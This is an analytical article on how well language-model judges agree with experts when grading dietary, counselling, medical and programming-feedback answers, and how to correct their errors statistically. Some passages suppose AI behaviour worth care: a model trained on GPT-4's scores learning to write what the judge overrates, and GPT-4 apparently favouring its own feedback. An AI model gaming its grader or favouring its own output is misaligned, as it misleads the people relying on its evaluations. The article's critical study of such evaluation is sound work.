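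The gap between GPT-4 and the experts may still be wider than it looks. Each of GPT-4's percentages corresponds to a whole number of questions, which would be the case if Szymanski and colleagues compared it with a single expert verdict per question, such as the majority's. A majority verdict is easier to match than one person's. If all the questions were equally divisive, 75% agreement between pairs of dietitians would mean that each dietitian sided with the majority about 85% of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75. GPT-4 would then be about 20 points behind a typical dietitian rather than 10.

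Szymanski and colleagues also asked about five aspects of the answers, such as accuracy and clarity. They asked only two of these questions about each pair of answers, so each aspect had about ten comparisons per field. With so few comparisons, one changed verdict moves GPT-4's agreement rate with the experts by about ten points, and seven matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 40% and 89%. Even if GPT-4 were equally good at all five aspects, its best and worst rates would typically differ by about 35 points by chance. These rates therefore can't show which aspects GPT-4 judges well, and the written reasons are more informative.

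### Harmful advice and the look of clarity

The experts rejected some answers because the advice was harmful or out of date, but GPT-4's explanations did not mention these faults. GPT-4 also tended to mistake detail for clarity. A patient may find a longer answer with more steps and figures harder to follow.

In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five models, including GPT-4, wrote criteria for judging answers. For a question about weight loss, one dietitian wrote that the answer should not include specific diets "such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting". A Google model wrote that it should advise against "potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans". The two criteria have the same aim, but the dietitian's rules out intermittent fasting, while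 a judge using the model's has to decide whether fasting is harmful and could pass an answer that recommends it.

Some of these decisions are matters of professional opinion. For a patient with Crohn's disease, one dietitian wanted the answer to set a fluid target in ounces equal to half the person's weight in pounds. Another dietitian might not use that rule, and a judge that ignored it would not necessarily be wrong.

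Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench*, gathered reasons on a much larger scale. Five mental health professionals rated answers from three models and a therapist to each of 100 questions from a public counselling forum, without knowing who had written each answer. They also marked the passages they objected to and explained why. Nine model judges then rated the same answers by the same criteria, using single-answer grading.

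Most of the judges were too generous, often giving model-written answers perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency. All of them gave every source the lowest possible toxicity score. Most failed to find any of the toxic or factually wrong sentences that at least two professionals had marked. Some found a little of the unauthorised medical advice, but none found it reliably. Missing such passages is a more serious failure than preferring a different tone.

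Part of the disagreement over medical advice is about professional boundaries. The professionals objected when a model suggested standard treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, because a clinician should adapt and supervise them. They also flagged medical advice in 17% of the human therapists' answers, a higher rate than for any of the three models. A judge with accurate information about these therapies could still miss that an online answer shouldn't recommend them.

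*CounselBench* also reports that the judges ranked the models differently from the professionals, with every judge placing Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4. The professionals' average ratings for the two were nearly equal, at 3.26 and 3.28 out of 5, which makes the difference in ranking weaker evidence of disagreement.

### Why lay raters agreed with GPT-4 more often

In a follow-up, Szymanski and colleagues had lay people compare the answers. The lay people agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time, or 76% when GPT-4 had been told to act as an expert. The researchers attribute this to companies training chat models on ordinary people's preferences, which leads the models to judge as a lay reader would.

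As this explanation predicts, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert made it agree more with the experts and less with the lay raters. But if the lay raters also judged 25 questions, each shift amounts to one question, and the difference between 80% and 64% amounts to four questions.

The prompt's wording may instead explain the difference. Szymanski and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the "human-preferred" answer, and a model following that instruction literally would try to predict what people in general like, whatever its training. Repeating the comparison with a prompt that asks for the safest or most accurate answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

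GPT-4 and the lay raters may also have agreed because neither noticed the errors. If two raters can't tell that dietary advice is out of date, both have to choose by what they can see, such as organisation and amount of detail. They would then often agree even if the model had never learned from lay preferences.

The criteria from 2026 count somewhat against the training explanation. Lay users wanted plain language, clear headings, bullet points and food they could afford. The models mostly restated the prompt's requirements, so their written criteria did not closely resemble those of lay users. But a model may favour a neatly arranged answer without listing neatness as a criterion, so the explanation remains plausible, though the evidence for it is thin.

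### Physicians and GPT-4.1 on HealthBench

A judge asked only which of two answers is better has to decide what matters. A 2026 paper on model responses to people with psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, cites an earlier mental health study in which LLM judges hardly agreed with people, and suggests that broad criteria and a ten-point scale may have been the cause. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses narrower questions. Physicians wrote criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, such as whether a response tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. GPT-4.1 receives the conversation, the response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets it.

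To test this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 combinations of a response and a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored similarly in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), reaching 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 of these combinations.

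When a model grader and a physician pass the same share of responses, Cohen's kappa equals twice the macro F1 minus one. By that conversion, GPT-4.1's kappa with physicians was roughly 0.42. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.672 between physicians, which converts to a kappa of about 0.34, and a macro F1 of 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model. Both models therefore agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, though the physicians' agreement was low.

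Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in overall strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, whereas harsh and lenient raters had caused much of the disagreement over compliance with the EU's AI Act. Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases might therefore improve agreement, though only a little, since missing information and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of that variation depended on the particular case in ways nobody has yet explained.

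Newer graders differ from one another mainly in strictness. In *MAM-AI*, a paper about a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar, Ren (2026) tested five of them on 6,853 combinations from the same collection. The table covers the verdicts that physicians agreed on.

| Grader | Share of "met" criteria it also passed | Share of "not met" criteria it also failed | Balanced accuracy (average of the two) |
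|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70% |
| Nemotron-253B | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76% |

Llama-4 Maverick had the highest raw agreement, at 88.7%, and GPT-5 the lowest, at 71.8%, but a grader that always answered "met" would reach 85.2%. GPT-5 caught far more of the failures than Llama did, but it also failed 30% of the criteria that physicians passed. This strictness contrasts with GPT-4's leniency on programming feedback.

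### What specific criteria leave out

OpenAI's comparison with physicians covers only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, and agreement on the shared criteria doesn't guarantee agreement on those. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B graded a model that OpenAI had already scored with GPT-4.1. Gemma gave it 6.9 points more on the full benchmark but 6.4 points less on the shared criteria, so it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the shared ones.

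Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested graders on the specific kind in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine, with 1,022 criteria, and had two physicians judge one response per consultation. Physician coauthors then led a review that settled the disagreements. Nine grader configurations reached a macro F1 of 0.795 to 0.851 against the settled labels, compared with 0.756 between the two physicians.

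The graders were compared with reviewed labels and the physicians only with each other, so the graders' higher kappas don't show that all nine were better than a physician. The physicians' kappa was 0.51. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each physician would have a kappa of about √0.51, or 0.71, with a perfect set of labels. The best grader, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, reached 0.70, so it was probably about as accurate as one physician. GPT-6.1-Sol had the lowest kappa of the nine, about 0.59, and was probably less accurate.

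A grader can also apply a criterion correctly and still give a bad mark if the criterion is wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and one case both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medication. Other criteria were wrong only in a new setting. A chest-pain case from Brazil required the response to name a Brazilian emergency number. After translation into Japanese, none of 54 responses met that criterion, although 48 gave 119, the correct number in Japan.

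Model judges don't always match experts closely on narrow yes-or-no questions, either. In another part of *CounselBench*, clinicians wrote 120 questions, each designed to provoke one of six faults, such as recommending a specific medication or speculating about symptoms. Five other professionals checked nine models' responses for the intended fault. Eight model judges did the same check, using a definition and an example of each fault that they were given. Measured against the professionals' answers, the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.50, and GPT-4 had 0.35.

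About 26% of the responses contained the fault, according to the published rates. A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore have an F1 of about 0.42, higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4's accuracy of 0.70 and its F1 imply that it found only about three in ten of the faults. GPT-4 still had to decide whether a remark amounted to speculation or an unsupported assumption, which is harder than checking whether a response includes an ambulance number.

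Model judges also miss errors in medicine, as they do in feedback on students' work, when nobody tells them what to look for. For *MeditronFO*, a clinician checked 60 items of machine-written medical training data and found factual errors in six and unsafe recommendations in four. Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 Google model, each found three of the six errors and two of the four unsafe recommendations. Ten faults are too few for a reliable rate, but Gemma missed half of them, even though it matched physicians as well as they matched each other when it had one of HealthBench's shared criteria to check.

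## What an imperfect judge can be used for

A judge's mistakes do more harm when people use its grades to check individual messages than when they use them to estimate an overall pass rate. A false pass can mislead the student who receives the message, but over thousands of messages the false passes and false fails partly cancel out. Jain and colleagues combined 14 judges of programming feedback and rejected a suggestion whenever at least four of the judges did. This panel caught only 31% of the invalid suggestions, but for every model, its estimate of the share of valid feedback was within 2.8 percentage points of the true figure. The estimates were close because the panel wrongly passed about five of every 100 suggestions and wrongly failed about four.

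### Checking feedback before a student sees it

Koutcheme and colleagues advise against using a judge to check individual pieces of feedback before students receive them. Their agreement figures are averages, so GPT-4 could still misjudge any given message. On the Dart programs, a GPT-4 check would have let through about half of the feedback that described a nonexistent problem.

False passes would matter less if students could spot bad feedback themselves. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, tested this with 11 first-year computer science students in Barcelona. The students read four programs with GPT-4 Turbo's feedback on each and decided whether the feedback identified real errors. They had no time limit and could run the code. Two of the programs checked whether any rotation of a string reads the same backwards,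 and two compressed strings such as AAABB to A3B2.

| Student's program | GPT-4 Turbo's feedback | Students who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, faulty | Correct | 11 of 11 |
| Rotation, faulty | Missed the real errors | 3 of 9 |
| Compression, faulty | Correct but incomplete | 5 of 10 |
| Compression, working | Invented problems | 6 of 10 |

The students accepted wrong feedback in 9 of 19 cases, so they caught about half, much as GPT-4 did on Dart. Some said the wrong feedback seemed "perfect". Many of those who judged correctly had followed the suggestions and run the code. Four messages are too few for a reliable rate, but a teacher could hardly count on beginners to catch the errors the judge misses.

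In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students followed incorrect advice from ChatGPT to a wrong answer in only 13 of 315 quiz conversations. That low count is only partly reassuring, because it also depends on how often the advice was wrong, and students ignored incorrect advice and answered correctly in only 9 conversations. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who knew more about programming were better at accepting helpful advice and rejecting misleading advice (a correlation of 0.37), so beginners, who need the feedback most, are probably the easiest to mislead.

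Koutcheme and colleagues suggest that the judge could assist a human evaluator instead, but the human may then adopt the judge's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label made the wrong decision 66% of the time, and people recruited online did so 76% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestion were wrong significantly less often. Asking people to form their own view first may not be enough. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), 39% of the students who wrote a hint before seeing GPT's version then produced hints that showed its bad influence, compared with 17% of those who saw it from the start. The participants were students writing hints in 2023, and teachers grading feedback may be harder to sway.

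### Rewriting the feedback that a judge rejects

A judge can still improve feedback if each rejection triggers a rewrite. Good feedback that is wrongly rejected then only has to be rewritten, and the teacher agreed with most of GPT-4's rejections on Dart. But rewriting does not make the judge's passes more trustworthy. If the model writing the feedback can't find a bug, each new attempt is another chance for bad feedback to pass. A judge that passes half of all bad feedback would pass at least one of three bad attempts 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³), if its verdicts were independent.

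Rejections also become less reliable as feedback improves. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) reports that 92.5% of the written feedback in one course was helpful. For every 100 messages in that course, a judge that passed 95% of good feedback and half of bad feedback would reject about 4.6 good messages and 3.8 bad ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. GPT-4's rejections on Dart were reliable partly because so much of that feedback was bad.

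Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, replaced most of the judge's opinion with a practical test. GPT-4 writes a detailed explanation of the bug and a one-sentence hint, using a failing test case and, where possible, a corrected program. GPT-3.5 then plays the student. It tries to repair the program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it, and software runs the exercise's tests on every repair. The system accepts the hint if two conditions hold:

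- the explanation does not reduce the number of working repairs;
- with the explanation, at least five repairs work, or at least three more than without it.

One student's program merged two strings in the wrong order when the second was longer, and GPT-4 wrongly attributed the error to how the program handled the leftover letters. Across three attempts at a hint, GPT-3.5 repaired the program in 8, 6 and 5 of ten tries without GPT-4's explanation and in none with it, so the system rejected all three hints. A human tutor can then take over.

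On three sets of Python programs, experts rated 95% to 98% of the hints that passed the check as good, compared with 82% to 93% of hints without the check and about 92% of hints from human tutors. The system produced a hint that passed for 73% to 88% of the programs, but for only 48% to 60% when it had a single attempt. Using GPT-4 as the student made the check less precise, because GPT-4 often repaired the program even when the explanation was wrong.

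These results come from only 79 programs. The prompt also told GPT-3.5 to stop if it found the explanation incorrect or confusing, so some rejections may reflect its judgement rather than a failed repair. The check could also miss an invented problem that doesn't interfere with the repair. The method needs reliable tests, but in the classroom study only 66% of model-generated test cases were valid, and legal essays have no equivalent test.

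Even a simple test can help. In the Barcelona study, the fourth program worked, so running its tests would have exposed the invented problems that six students accepted.

A later system, *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026), relies more on the teacher. An instructor revises one flawed message, and the system turns the revision into a rule that the instructor can inspect and apply to other messages. With 16 instructors, the resulting feedback met 91% of their own criteria, compared with 57% for a version that used plain-language criteria. A language model still decides where each rule applies, so it can miss a bug. Instructors may also miss things. When Tang and colleagues watched ten instructors check feedback, the instructors dealt with the message in 30% of cases without clicking on or selecting anything in the student's program, although they may have read the program.

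### Ranking models

Koutcheme and colleagues think an imperfect judge is better suited to comparing models, ideally alongside human evaluation. In the second half of their study, seven models wrote feedback on the Dart programs and GPT-4 graded it. GPT-4 judged that 99% of its own feedback met all three criteria, compared with 75% for Zephyr-7B-α and 70% for its successor, Zephyr-7B-β. GPT-3.5 did about as well as the Zephyr models. Meta's three Code Llama models did worse than both Zephyr models, although the largest has almost five times as many parameters.

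Even a very lenient judge can rank models correctly if it is equally lenient towards all of them, because the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. However, a bias towards one group of models does not cancel in a comparison, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out.

The Zephyr models' lead over Code Llama is therefore the part of the ranking most likely to be correct, since OpenAI built neither family. Even this comparison is not entirely neutral, because Hugging Face trained the Zephyr models partly on answers that GPT-4 had ranked, and they may have learned to write in a way that GPT-4 scores highly.

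The order of the two Zephyr models is much less certain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tests a difference by counting how many labels would have to change for it to disappear. For the two Zephyr models, seven or eight out of 150 would be enough, and GPT-4 disagreed with the teacher on 37 of the 150 completeness grades alone.

The 99% that GPT-4 gave its own feedback is the least trustworthy figure, because GPT-4 probably overlooks the same bugs when it grades as when it writes. The score is also higher than its earlier grading would suggest. On selectivity, GPT-4 had passed only 94% of the GPT-3.5 feedback that the teacher passed, so even flawless feedback should score about 94%. The difference could be due to chance, clearer feedback from GPT-4, or GPT-4's preference for its own output.

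Human experts found many more faults in GPT-4's feedback on Python programs. Experts working with Jain and colleagues rejected 13.5% of its suggestions, the highest share among the six models they labelled. Phung and colleagues report that experts found fault with 15% to 34% of its hints when it saw only the task and the student's program. GPT-4 may well have been the best of the seven writers, but its own grades are poor evidence for that and can't show how large its lead was.

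A judge that makes more errors on one model's answers than on another's can rank the two models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two judges to compare Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges put it more than 11 points behind because they were much worse at grading its answers. One of the judges was Gemma 4 31B, so a judge does not always favour a related model.

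### Scoring feedback to train a model

Scarlatos and colleagues used GPT-4's grades of mathematics feedback to train Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Their method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of messages about the same wrong answer. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

where w is the preferred message and l the other one, π is the probability that the model gives a message, and π₀ is the probability before this stage of training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. In effect, the model becomes more likely to write messages like w and less likely to write messages like l.

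In each pair, the message with the higher GPT-4 score was the preferred one. Training on such pairs can tolerate some leniency, because a judge that scores both messages too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Random mistakes also tend to average out over thousands of pairs, but consistent mistakes do not. If GPT-4 rewards confident but false diagnoses, the model being trained learns to write them.

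After training, the model's average score rose from 0.49 to 0.71, close to the teachers' 0.73. But GPT-4 also measured this gain, with the same rubric, so the score would rise whether the model had learned to help students or only to write what GPT-4 scores highly. The largest improvement was in diagnosis, where the share of messages that GPT-4 passed doubled from 43% to 86%, above the teachers' 82%. People had agreed with only 56% of GPT-4's passes on that criterion.

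The training was only partly circular, because some pairs were ranked without GPT-4's grades. In these pairs, the preferred message was the teacher's feedback on the student's actual answer, and the other was a teacher's feedback on a different answer. Adding them raised the score from 0.65 to 0.71, though GPT-4 was again the grader. Scarlatos and colleagues also read some of the messages and thought these pairs had made the model better at identifying students' errors, but they give no counts.

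Scarlatos and colleagues checked GPT-4 against human annotators on 80 messages, but none came from the trained model, so the check can't show whether training improved the feedback. Training pushes a model towards whatever the judge overrates, so the judge's error rates on ordinary messages may no longer apply. GPT-4's grades put correctness at 63% before training and 77% after. Teachers could test that gain by grading messages from both versions without knowing which were which. About 165 messages from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large. A second model would be a weaker check, since it might share GPT-4's errors. Scarlatos and colleagues leave a large human evaluation or a classroom study to future work.

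### Estimating quality across a course

A department may only want to know what share of a course's feedback is good. It can then correct for the judge's mistakes without finding out which grades are wrong. The formula of Collot and colleagues predicts the judge's pass rate from the true share of good feedback. Solving it for that share, x, gives

x = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

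Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.50, roughly GPT-4's figures on Dart. If it passes 75% of one model's feedback, the corrected share of good feedback is (0.75 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.46, or about 54%. If it passes 90% of another model's feedback, the corrected share is about 87%. The second correction is smaller because the second model gives less bad feedback for the judge to pass by mistake.

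Dividing by 0.46 more than doubles any error in the observed pass rate. If recall and specificity are estimated from 150 expert labels, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of error on the 54% of about 13 points either way, however many messages the judge grades. Using 150 labels to estimate the share directly, without the judge, would give a margin of about 8 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even in the most favourable case, a judge with equal recall and specificity is worth using only if both are at least about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set.

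For a judge like GPT-4, the formula is therefore useful mainly when old labels can be reused for new feedback, which requires the judge's error rates to stay the same. They may change if a better model makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose 70% of a new model's feedback is good, but the judge's specificity on it is only 0.30. The judge will pass 88%, and the formula, still assuming a specificity of 0.50, will give an estimate of 83%. With the same assumed rates, the formula would correct GPT-4's 99% for its own feedback to an impossible 107%, which suggests that those rates don't apply there.

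In Fiedler's biology comparison, using one set of error rates for both models turned Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 22 or 33 points, depending on the judge, which was worse than making no correction. More labels of the old kind would not have helped because, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* points out, a larger sample narrows the margin of error but does not make the old error rates apply to new material.

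The correction is more reliable when the judge is more accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, with a recall of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The correction divides by the sum of these two rates minus one, which is 0.84, so it magnifies errors only slightly. It still assumes that both rates are constant across the 65,704 pairs.

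Having too few bad examples can also make the correction for a judge's errors unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) based one estimate of specificity on three labels, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. In a course where 92.5% of the feedback is helpful, a random sample of 200 messages would contain only about 15 unhelpful ones.

Reusing human labels can work. Jain and colleagues used labels for five models to correct their 14 judges' grades, and their largest error was 1.2 points. Averaging the known rates of those five models, without any judge, would have missed GPT-4's rate by 7 points, so the judges' grades added information. But the method assumes that each judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every writer.

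A fresh sample of expert labels removes the need for that assumption. Suppose the judge passes 75% of 5,000 messages from a new model. A teacher grades 200 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The teacher passes 54% of the 200, and the judge passes 76%. The judge's pass rate is about 22 points too high on this feedback, so the estimate for all 5,000 is 75 − 22, or 53%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with the older formula, and Fiedler reports that a refined version, which gives a poor judge less weight, was more precise than that formula.

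The benefit is modest when the judge is this lenient. The margin of error would be about 7 points with the teacher's 200 labels alone, and adding the judge's grades reduces it to about 6, roughly what 75 more labels would achieve. Fresh labels also don't make up for a very poor judge. In the biology comparison, the estimate based on them had the right model ahead but put its lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring recall and specificity separately for each model before sharing labels between them. If the rates are stable, later evaluations of those models can reuse the labels.
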